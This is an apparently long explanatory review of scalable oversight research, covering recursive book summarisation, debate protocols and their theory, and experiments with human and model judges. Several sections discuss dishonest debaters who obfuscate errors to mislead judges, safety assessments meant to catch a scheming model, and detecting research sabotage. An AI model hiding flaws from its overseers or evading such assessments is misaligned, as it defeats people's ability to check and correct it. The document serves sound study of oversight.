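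In the second study, the ten people who worked without AI averaged 73%, but the group is too small to settle much, and that average could easily be off by eight or nine points. Individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two people did better than all 106 who had seen GPT-4's answer. Seeing the answer first may therefore make the strongest judges less accurate, and those are the judges a developer would most want to hire.

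A 2024 review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues cite, gives some reason for optimism about experts. People and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better.

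## Can a long output be checked without anyone reading all of it?

Decomposition and debate are more systematic than trusting a critic to flag the right passages. In decomposition, people judge small pieces, and a fixed structure connects those judgements to the whole. In debate, the judge reads only the part the two sides end up disputing.

### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI tried decomposition on whole books, mostly novels. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 that could process only 2,048 tokens at a time. A simple program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until a single summary covered the book. The result was a tree with the passages at the bottom and the final summary at the top.

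| Level | Summaries per book | What the labeller reads |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | About 200 | About 600 tokens of the book |
| First joining level | About 20 | 10 to 13 passage summaries, up to 128 tokens each |
| Second joining level | A few | Up to 8 summaries from the level below, up to 192 tokens each |
| Whole book | 1 | The few summaries from the level below, up to 384 tokens each |

At each point in the tree, a labeller either wrote a summary or chose the better of two written by the model, with summaries of earlier parts of the book for context. OpenAI then trained a reward model on the choices and used it for reinforcement learning. Labellers judged each summary only against the text it summarised. At the higher levels, that text was a set of summaries by the model, so nobody there checked anything against the book.

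Reading a whole book took a labeller over 12 hours, and summarising it took another hour. That is more than 50 times as long as one of the small tasks. Wu and colleagues estimated that in the time they spent on about 100,000 small labels, they could have had at most 2,000 books summarised.

The small tasks don't make it quicker to check a whole book. A labeller needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it, so checking all 200 passages would take about 13 hours. The method saves time because the developer can check a sample of the summaries and rely on the model to treat the others similarly. In this case, the model generalised well. A version trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the summary that joined them did about as well on whole books as a version trained on every level.

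For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. Labellers sometimes gave human summaries these scores too. But on average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones and often read like lists of events.

Ratings for whole books were also lower than for any of the individual tasks, because errors accumulate as summaries are themselves summarised. If each summary keeps a fact accurate 95% of the time, the fact will survive four levels only 81% of the time. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, and the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model saw only a short passage and reported a marriage proposal. A labeller checking summaries further up the tree would have no reason to doubt the proposal.

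Someone who doubts a statement in the final summary can trace it down the tree to the original passage. This works for isolated facts, but not for things the summary leaves out. Wu and colleagues give the example of small details that gradually build up love or resentment between characters. Each detail may be too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the final summary can omit a major theme of the book. Readers in the *FABLES* study met a related problem, because many of the errors they found could not be refuted by any single passage.

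Labellers also agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, which may help explain why training on the upper levels brought no improvement. Wu and colleagues wanted labellers to consult the book whenever the summaries were confusing, but this would have complicated the task, and their models couldn't read enough text to do the same. Models that can read a million tokens have removed the second obstacle.

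### When people can judge only short pieces

OpenAI's tree was a practical design, with no guarantee that good judgements about the parts would produce a good whole. Yan and Lipton (2024) looked for such a guarantee in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They assume people can give feedback only on outputs below a certain size, and ask whether a model can still learn to do a larger task well.

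In their setting, one part of the system chooses a series of goals and another takes the steps to reach each one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already suggested this kind of hierarchical learning as a promising approach to scalable oversight. For example, a coding agent might plan to reproduce a bug, find its cause, write a fix and run the tests. A reviewer could judge this short plan and the work on any one goal, even if the complete record was too long to read.

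Yan and Lipton first consider feedback in the form of scores. They construct a reward for each subtask and an algorithm that learns from feedback on the small pieces. Their guarantee concerns regret, the total amount by which the system falls short of the best possible behaviour over T attempts:

Regret(T) = (V* − V₁) + (V* − V₂) + … + (V* − V_T)

Here V* is the value of the best behaviour and V_t is the value of what the system does on attempt t. Yan and Lipton prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of attempts, T, so the average shortfall per attempt shrinks towards zero. For example, if regret grew like the square root of T, the average shortfall after 10,000 attempts would be a tenth of the average after 100.

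Yan and Lipton show that when people give comparisons instead of scores, the system needs feedback on the high-level choices as well as the small pieces. The coding example suggests why, since a reviewer who compares two ways of reproducing a bug learns which is better but not whether the agent should have spent its time on that bug. Yan and Lipton also design an algorithm that decides which comparisons to collect at each level.

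This result is encouraging for anyone who can get only short judgements, but it is theoretical and applies to tasks that already divide into goals and steps. It also concerns average performance over many attempts, so a developer who wants to know whether a particular run contained a harmful action would still have to look for it.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

A task can also be too broad for any one expert. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the example of a cardiologist, who may be able to rule out a heart condition without knowing what illness the patient has. The paper shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such judgements.

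Suppose a question has K possible answers, each from a different field. The developer picks one of the K specialists at random and asks whether the answer from that specialist's field is correct. A yes identifies the right answer, and a no rules out one wrong answer. Let A be the model's true accuracy, and let q be the share of questions with a "no" on which the model did not choose the answer that the specialist ruled out.

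If the model is right, it always avoids the ruled-out answer. If it is wrong, it has chosen one of K − 1 wrong answers, and each of them was equally likely to be the one ruled out. It therefore avoids that answer with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1), which gives

q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1), and so A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

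These labels carry less information than correct answers, so the developer needs more of them. Matching the precision of one ordinary label takes 1 + (K − 2)/A of these labels, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. For a model with 70% accuracy, that is about 4 labels with four options and about 27 with twenty. Yin and colleagues also used the estimate to choose between automatically generated designs for an AI agent, and the chosen designs performed better.

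The method helps when a question is too hard for any single judge, but it doesn't reduce the reading, because each specialist still has to study the case before ruling out any answers. It estimates how often a model is right over many questions without showing whether any particular answer is right. It also needs a list of possible answers, which a research report or an agent's trajectory doesn't have.

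### Debate as a search down one branch

In each of these methods, the developer decides in advance how to divide the work, whereas in debate the division depends on what the two sides dispute. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the basic game in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

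*AI safety via debate* gives the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, advising a traveller on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument to a point the judge can settle, and a debater who abandons that line loses. They don't have to list every argument about beaches, prices and weather.

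All the arguments and replies together form an enormous tree, and a debate follows a single branch of it. If both debaters are strong, the result on that branch is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, someone who can't evaluate individual moves in the board game Go can still learn which of two professionals is better by watching them play and counting the score.

For example, an agent might spend days testing software and leave a log of a million tokens. Alice claims that the log records 312 failed tests, but Bob says there are 313. In each round, Alice divides the disputed part in half and states how many failures each half contains. Bob picks the half whose count he disputes, and they continue with that half.

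| Rounds completed | Tokens still in dispute | Failures Alice says they contain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 312 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 172 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 80 |
| 5 | 31,250 | 11 |
| 10 | 977 | 1 |

The judge checks in each round that Alice's numbers add up. After ten rounds, the judge reads the last passage, which is about 1,000 tokens long, finds two failures where Alice claimed one, and rules for Bob. At 250 words a minute, reading that passage takes about three minutes, while reading the whole log would take 50 hours. If Alice's total had been correct, she could have given the correct count for every half, and Bob would have had no error to find.

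This depends on several conditions:

- If the claim about the whole is false, at least one claim about a part must also be false. Counts have this property, because two correct halves can't add up to a wrong total. A claim that a report is well argued doesn't divide so neatly.
- The honest debater must be able to tell which part is wrong. Bob can do this because he can read the log and count.
- The judge must see the real text. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters can't usefully argue about a coin toss if nobody ever reveals the coin. If Alice could forge the last passage, she could win with any number.
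- The judge must be able to decide about the last passage without the rest of the file. The request for a hand in *Pride and Prejudice* would fail this test.
- The debaters must really compete. If Bob went along with Alice's false count, the judge would never see the error.

Many disputes don't need halving, because the objector can go straight to the problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate between a coder and a reviewer about a large change to a program. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value, and the coder defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer then disputes one step, where the program calls a library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system uses a different version of the library. The judge only has to look up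 which version is installed.

Here the debate also makes the judgement easier, since checking a version number takes less skill than reviewing the program. That won't always happen. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater says the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and the other says the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. The judge may not know what most of the words mean. The debaters then have to continue until they reach a logical step simple enough for the judge to check, and people may not be able to follow them.

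Irving and colleagues suggest training a reward model on human verdicts and having it, rather than a person, judge most debates during training. If judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, this model could be less capable than the debaters and need less data. Like direct expert labelling, debate still relies on generalising from a limited number of human judgements, but each judgement should take less effort.

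### How little the judge needs to inspect

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to estimate how far debate could extend a judge's reach. They replaced the human judge with a fast program H that answers yes or no, and assumed that the debaters play perfectly. Each extra statement lets the same judge settle harder questions:

- H(q): the judge answers question q directly.
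- There is an x such that H(q, x) is true: one AI system supplies an answer or proof x, and the judge checks it.
- There is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is true: Alice supplies x, Bob replies with any objection y, and Alice still wins.

If the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the question's size n, such as n² or n³, debate can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Irving and colleagues present the PSPACE result as an analogy, since no real model can debate perfectly on all such problems.

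Assuming perfect play is a problem because an honest debater might need an impossible amount of computation to answer a dishonest one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which the honest side needs little more work than solving the problem takes, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements also stays fixed as the task gets longer.

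One example is a language model that drafts a long legal contract, where one misplaced comma could cost millions. Alice writes out a complete argument that the contract is correct, including every small judgement it depends on. Bob either accepts the argument or points to one step he considers wrong, and the human examines only that step. The human therefore reads the same small number of sentences whether the contract is ten pages long or a thousand.

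Human judgements vary, so the researchers also treat each one as a probability that a rater will say yes. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and leaves one out because of a flaw in its method. She must estimate the probability that a human rater would agree about the flaw, say 75%. If Bob disputes her estimate, several raters consider the question, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them agree with her about the flaw.

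Small errors in these estimates could add up over a long argument. The proof therefore requires a limit, K, on how sensitive the conclusion is. If every probability changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer can change by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. Even so, with K = 1, the protocol as written would collect about 20 million judgements on the disputed step. Proofs like this are rarely optimised for the smallest possible number, so a practical version might need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

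Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how little of a debate the judge has to look at. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to be sure of reaching the correct verdict. A bit is a single 0 or 1, and the judge may inspect bits of the debate or of the original input. The question has a yes-or-no answer, and n is the number of bits in the input. Their main theorem is

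PSPACE/poly = the problems that debate can settle with O(log n) inspected bits

PSPACE/poly is a slightly larger version of PSPACE in which the computer may also use a fixed set of notes for each input length, prepared in advance and of reasonable length. It contains the problems that debates of reasonable length can settle with an efficient judge. O(log n) means that the number of inspected bits grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of n, so doubling the input adds only a fixed number of bits to inspect.

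The proof again relies on one debater pointing to the other's mistake. Any efficient judge's reasoning can be broken into m elementary steps, each of which combines two bits into one. After the ordinary debate, Alice writes down the result of every step. Bob writes down the number of one step that he says is wrong. Reading this number takes log₂ m bits, and the judge then inspects the two bits that went into the step and the one that came out. The total is

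log₂ m + 3

For an efficient judge, m is at most some fixed power of n, so the total grows in proportion to log n. The judge can't do much better. If it makes ℓ yes-or-no inspections, each depending on the last, it can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different bits of the input. If every bit could affect the answer, the judge must be able to reach all n bits, so ℓ must be at least log₂ n.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that for an input of a million bits, where log₂ n is about 20, the judge needs only around 20 inspections however complex the problem is. But this is the minimum for questions that depend on the whole input, and the guaranteed number can be higher. If the judge's reasoning takes n² steps, the formula gives 43 inspections, still a tiny fraction of the million bits.

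The theorem doesn't prove that the ten-round debate about the log would work. Both involve logarithms, since halving a million tokens about twenty times would leave one token. But the theorem limits the number of bits inspected by a judge who follows a fixed program and knows exactly what each bit is supposed to represent, while the person in the example has to read and understand 1,000 tokens of ordinary text. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and it doesn't limit how much they write. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power, and tests with real language models, among the open problems.

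All these results also assume that the judge gets the last step right. The 2023 work allows for human judgements that vary at random, but leaves open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions. A bias that every expert shares would therefore be as serious a problem for debate as for direct labelling.

### Errors that neither side can find

In the log example, Bob could find the wrong half by counting, but an honest debater can't always locate the error. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and fixed several weaknesses in the rules. They still found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In *Debate update*, they called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

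Prime numbers give an example. Suppose a very large number x is the product of two large primes, but Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor of x. A quick test shows Bob that x is not prime, so at least one of these claims must be false. But he would have to find a factor to pick the right range, and that could take any computer too long. He can only guess, and Alice then divides the range he chose into smaller ones.

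The judge can't rule against Alice whenever Bob insists there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument. The problem could easily arise with long outputs. Both debaters might know from a failed test that a large program is faulty, but not know which of its thousands of functions is responsible.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out her full argument, down to steps that a person could check. For a large program, she would have to document how and why every piece works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this full argument can be far too long for an AI system to write, even when a version that another AI system could check is quite short. The debaters would then have to explore the full argument by breaking it into smaller problems as they go, without writing it all out, and this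 brings back the obfuscated arguments.

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes what Bob has to do. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one. He gives the probability that each is true, and Alice must then choose one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that smaller claim, and a human judgement settles the last one. If p is Bob's probability and z is 1 when a check supports the claim and 0 when it doesn't, Alice's reward for that round is, apart from a scaling factor,

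- z − p, if she said that p was too low;
- p − z, if she said that p was too high;
- 0, if she accepted p.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In every round but the last, the check uses Bob's own probabilities for the next set of smaller claims, so he also has to be consistent.

Suppose Alice makes ten claims and both debaters know that exactly one is false, but neither knows which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is too low by only 0.1 and she gains very little. If she hides the error again in the next round, the gap falls to about 0.01, so obfuscation is no longer worthwhile. But if all ten claims are true and Alice knows it, Bob will lose if he gives them low probabilities, because she can follow one of them down to a human judgement that proves him wrong. The rewards grow from round to round, so her gain from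 that judgement outweighs anything she lost earlier.

The guarantee for honest provers depends on two assumptions. The first is that an honest Alice knows whether each smaller claim in her argument is correct. The second, stability, is that her conclusion isn't too sensitive to errors in any of them. If each smaller claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, for some fairly small number ρ.

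Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with the claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of the studies do, critics would have to overturn a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, to remove the majority, so ρ = 4. An argument that fails if any one of its thousand steps is wrong has ρ = 1,000.

If an honest Alice can't find a stable argument, the protocol will reject her claim even if it is true. Bob can still defeat false arguments without the stability assumption, so the protocol becomes less useful when the assumption fails, but not less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that in software, this would push the coding debater to supply plenty of tests, so that the case for the program survives doubts about any one of them.

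The proven bound on Bob's computation is loose, although the researchers describe his computation as comparable to Alice's. If each claim splits into two parts that must both be true, ρ is 2, and ten levels of splitting guarantee an honest Alice a reward of only 1/2,048. Bob's errors must be smaller than this for the result to be meaningful, and the bound grows with the inverse square of the error allowed, which alone contributes a factor of more than four million. The bound also grows very quickly with the number of claims at each level. With ten claims, as in the example above, one factor is 2³⁰, or about a billion. These are worst-case figures, and a trained model might do well with much less computation.

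The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects its main theorem, which was wrong because of how the original version defined stability.

### Parts that fail together

These methods assume that someone can combine judgements about the parts into a judgement about the whole. In the log example, this takes only addition. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this step could be much harder for some of the most important judgements about AI systems.

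In one hypothetical safety assessment of a new model, AI agents have written ten research papers, each providing evidence that the model is not scheming. Each paper might be sound on its own terms, but all ten might rely on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that each paper's method would miss a scheming model 30% of the time. If the methods fail independently, the probability that all ten miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case every method fails. Otherwise, each method fails independently with probability u. Then

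P(all ten miss it) = 0.05 + 0.95 × u¹⁰

If u is about 26%, each method still misses 30% of scheming models overall, but the probability that all ten methods miss a given scheming model is just over 5%, more than 8,000 times as high as before. A judge who examined the papers one at a time would find the same 30% miss rate in both cases.

The same thing can happen in an ordinary research report. Ten articles that all repeat one press release look like ten pieces of evidence, and someone who checks each citation separately will find them all accurate.

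A debater could point out the shared source or theory, but the judge would then have to decide how likely the theory is to be wrong and how many of the conclusions depend on it. The judge could not settle either question by checking a single passage. Bowkis and colleagues add that groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated, so comparing papers in pairs might not reveal the problem.

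Irving and colleagues foresaw part of this difficulty in 2018. They suggested that debaters who combine several weak pieces of evidence should state their confidence in each, so that an opponent can attack a point only if the stated confidence is too high. But even if each of the ten papers stated its 30% failure rate correctly, the combined conclusion could still be far too confident.

The stability condition in prover-estimator debate offers some protection, because a stable conclusion has to survive small errors in the parts however those errors are correlated. But a 30% failure rate is not small. The case for the model's safety relies on the assumption that the ten papers fail independently, and that assumption does not help it meet the stability condition.

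Relying on fewer papers would make the correlations simpler. An AI agent could select the most important papers, but people would have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent carry out a few new studies to capture what the larger body of research found. Another agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would measure how much the new studies had captured. People could then read those few studies properly.

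Some of the smaller questions would remain difficult even without correlations. For example, experts may disagree about how relevant an experiment on one model is as evidence about another. Bowkis and colleagues think decomposition is still useful if people can judge such questions more reliably than the original one, but they leave open how often this is true in alignment research.

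## Do people and models judge better after a debate?

The theorems about debate assume skilled debaters and a judge who gets the last step right. Experiments can test the simpler question of whether a person or a model chooses the right answer more often after reading two opposing arguments. In the experiments below, nobody trains a model on the verdicts, and the judge usually reads the whole exchange instead of following a dispute down to a single step.

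The experiments use two designs, which roughly match the two difficulties with long outputs. In a hidden-text design, the debaters have read a document that the judge can't see, or can see only briefly, so the judge is like someone supervising an output that is too long to read. In a visible-text design, the judge sees everything the debaters see but has less knowledge or ability, so the task is hard to judge even after reading.

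### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Most hidden-text studies use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words. Most of the texts are science-fiction stories, so judges can rarely answer from general knowledge.

The first results were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to each question, in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotations from the story. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to look at this material and the story. They did better with the quotations than with the story alone, but adding the arguments didn't help them further. The writers worked independently, so neither side could point out the other's mistakes.

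Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added counter-arguments. They kept the better half of 32 judges and allowed up to five minutes per judgement. Judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2% of the time with the arguments and counter-arguments as well. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers gave judges a stronger reason to abstain if unsure, the arguments still made no difference.

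Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story completely. Their 19 participants, most of them competitive debaters at New York University, took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was

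log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Someone who said 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. After two continuations, a judge who gave the right answer 95% would score −0.17, and one who gave it 5% would score −4.42, so a confident mistake was very costly.

The baseline was consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who has read the story. The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend, and that answer was wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0. The average score was −0.89 for debate and −1.24 for consultancy, so judges in consultancies would have scored better on average by always giving each answer a 50% probability.

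The two groups were not fully comparable, because the researchers introduced consultancy partway through the project, when some of the debaters had changed. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, the difference disappeared: judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence than people did, and it defended wrong answers so badly that judges often recognized them as wrong.

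Some of the judges' mistakes in human debates look avoidable. In 46% of the mistakes, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In a third, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching answers, which gave the debaters no chance to respond. In consultancy, the most common problem was that the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a more skilful consultant would presumably hide it better.

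### How well would a careful reader do?

Michael and colleagues estimated that the highest achievable accuracy on their questions was about 92.5%, which puts their debate judges 8.5 points below the ceiling. They did not measure this by letting people read the stories and answer. Instead, they asked the debaters, who had read the stories, to rate whether each official answer was really correct. The debaters considered about 10% of the answers ambiguous and 3% wrong. If a perfect reader matches the official answer on half of the ambiguous questions and none of the wrong ones, the expected accuracy is

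1 − 0.10/2 − 0.03 = 0.92

The small difference from 92.5% is probably due to rounding. The ceiling therefore accounts for faults in the answer key but not for the mistakes a real reader would make. It may also be slightly too low, because a reader who disagreed with an official answer might still have guessed that it was the intended one.

An earlier study of QuALITY found that people with unlimited reading time got 89% of its hard questions right. But Michael and colleagues used only questions that all of those readers had answered correctly, so a careful reader should do better than 89% on them.

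Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did measure how much reading helped, but only for a model, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. Three rounds of debate produced a transcript of at most 900 words, again with verified quotations.

| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judge |
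|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The full story | Not tested | 92.5% |

This 92.5% is the accuracy a model achieved by reading the stories, and it matches the earlier ceiling only by coincidence. Debate closed a little under two thirds of the gap between a model that had only the question and one that had the story. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested four model judges on QuALITY and two other hidden-text tasks. Every judge did best when it read the text itself, including the weakest, which had 7 billion parameters.

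The positive results don't really contradict the earlier null results, because the comparisons differ. Parrish and colleagues gave judges the quotations with and without the arguments, so they measured only what the arguments added. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the unaided judges had no evidence from the story. The 28-point improvement after debate therefore includes the benefit of seeing the relevant passages, which may have helped more than the arguments did.

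Finding the relevant passages is useful in itself when a document is too long to read, but only if the judge can trust the quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without verification, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right.

### Does persuasive skill help the truth?

A supervisor needs a method that keeps working as the models become better at arguing. Khan and colleagues tested this by making debaters of different strengths argue against each other. They rated each debater with Elo scores, the system used in chess, separately for when it defended right and wrong answers. If a debater has a rating of E_C when defending the correct answer and E_I when defending the incorrect one, then in a debate between two copies of it the judge should choose correctly with probability

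1 / (1 + 10^((E_I − E_C)/400))

An accuracy of 76% corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points for the side with the correct answer. In these experiments, this advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive overall, so judges became more accurate. Extra persuasiveness helped consultants most when they were defending wrong answers, so judges became less accurate.

Kenton and colleagues also found that judges did better with stronger debaters, but the effect was smaller. It was clearer on hidden-text tasks than on others. Both teams used models that developers had already trained to be honest, which may have made those models unusually poor at defending falsehoods. A model that had learned to deceive might not show the same pattern.

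Judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. When Khan and colleagues discarded human verdicts with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of them. A developer could use such a threshold to select labels for training, although the questions that judges find hardest would then go unlabelled. Confidence was less reliable in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, where debate judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

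### When nothing is hidden

When the judge can see the text, debate can no longer help by revealing evidence, so it can help only by improving the judge's reasoning. Kenton and colleagues tested this on questions in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and each judge also answered the questions without help.

Debate beat consultancy on these questions but had little advantage over having the judge answer directly. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro's improvement was within the noise. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself. Three rounds were no better than one, although in theory successive rounds narrow a dispute to something the judge can settle. Kenton and colleagues suspected that training had prepared the judges better for answering questions than for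 judging debates.

People may benefit more, particularly when they start with mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether a claim was true, discussed it with either one (consultancy) or two (debate) copies of GPT-4o that could cite sources, and then judged it again. They were right 70.1% of the time after debate and 60.0% after consultancy.

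People's accuracy rose from 63.2% in their first answers to 70.1% after debate, and fell slightly with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate therefore improved on their unaided judgement by about seven points, less than its ten-point advantage over consultancy. The gain from debate was almost the same for both groups, but its advantage over consultancy was much larger among people with mainstream views, because consultancy had made them less accurate.

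*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true and a false statement on each topic. The study collected 507 human judgements across five experiments, but only one experiment tested the basic debate format. In that experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within the noise.

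Accuracy before the debate was low partly because of the design, in which about half of the participants in each experiment began with a false belief about the topic. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, 15 more of whom were right after the debate than before it. The improvement is significant, but the final figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Debate seems to have corrected some mistaken beliefs without making people reliably more accurate than chance.

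Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When Carro and colleagues weighted votes by each judge's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further, so a developer could save time by collecting each judge's verdict separately.

The model judges did not improve consistently. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers gave them no beliefs to start from.

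| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The contrast in the paper's title is a little misleading, because all of these models were more accurate before the debate than the people were after it. A judge that already knows most of the answers has few mistakes to correct and many right answers that it could change to wrong ones.

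The comparison is fairer in runs where Carro and colleagues instructed half of the model judges to believe something false, so that the models also started near 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while the other three large models hardly changed. But a model instructed to hold a false belief may not respond to arguments as a mistaken person would.

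*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) found little or no benefit from debate over a lone judge on research codebases, which are closer to the long outputs that developers need to supervise.

### Is one critique enough?

In a February 2026 test, Elasky and Nakasako let debaters choose their own answers to coding and reasoning problems. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Judges who saw the proposed answers without any arguments did as well as or better than judges in either format. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to accept an answer that sounded plausible.

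A different format worked better in Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model proposes a solution, and a second copy acts as critic and decides whether to agree with it. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Neither model has an assigned position, so the baseline doesn't force a consultant to lie.

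Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Accuracy alone can overstate the skill of a judge who accepts everything. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38, the average of about 0.76 on correct solutions and 0 on incorrect ones.

The first five rows of the table cover the pairings in the original study. The last three come from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 follow-up by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal.

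| Task | Proposer and critic / judge | Solution only | Solution and defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
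| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
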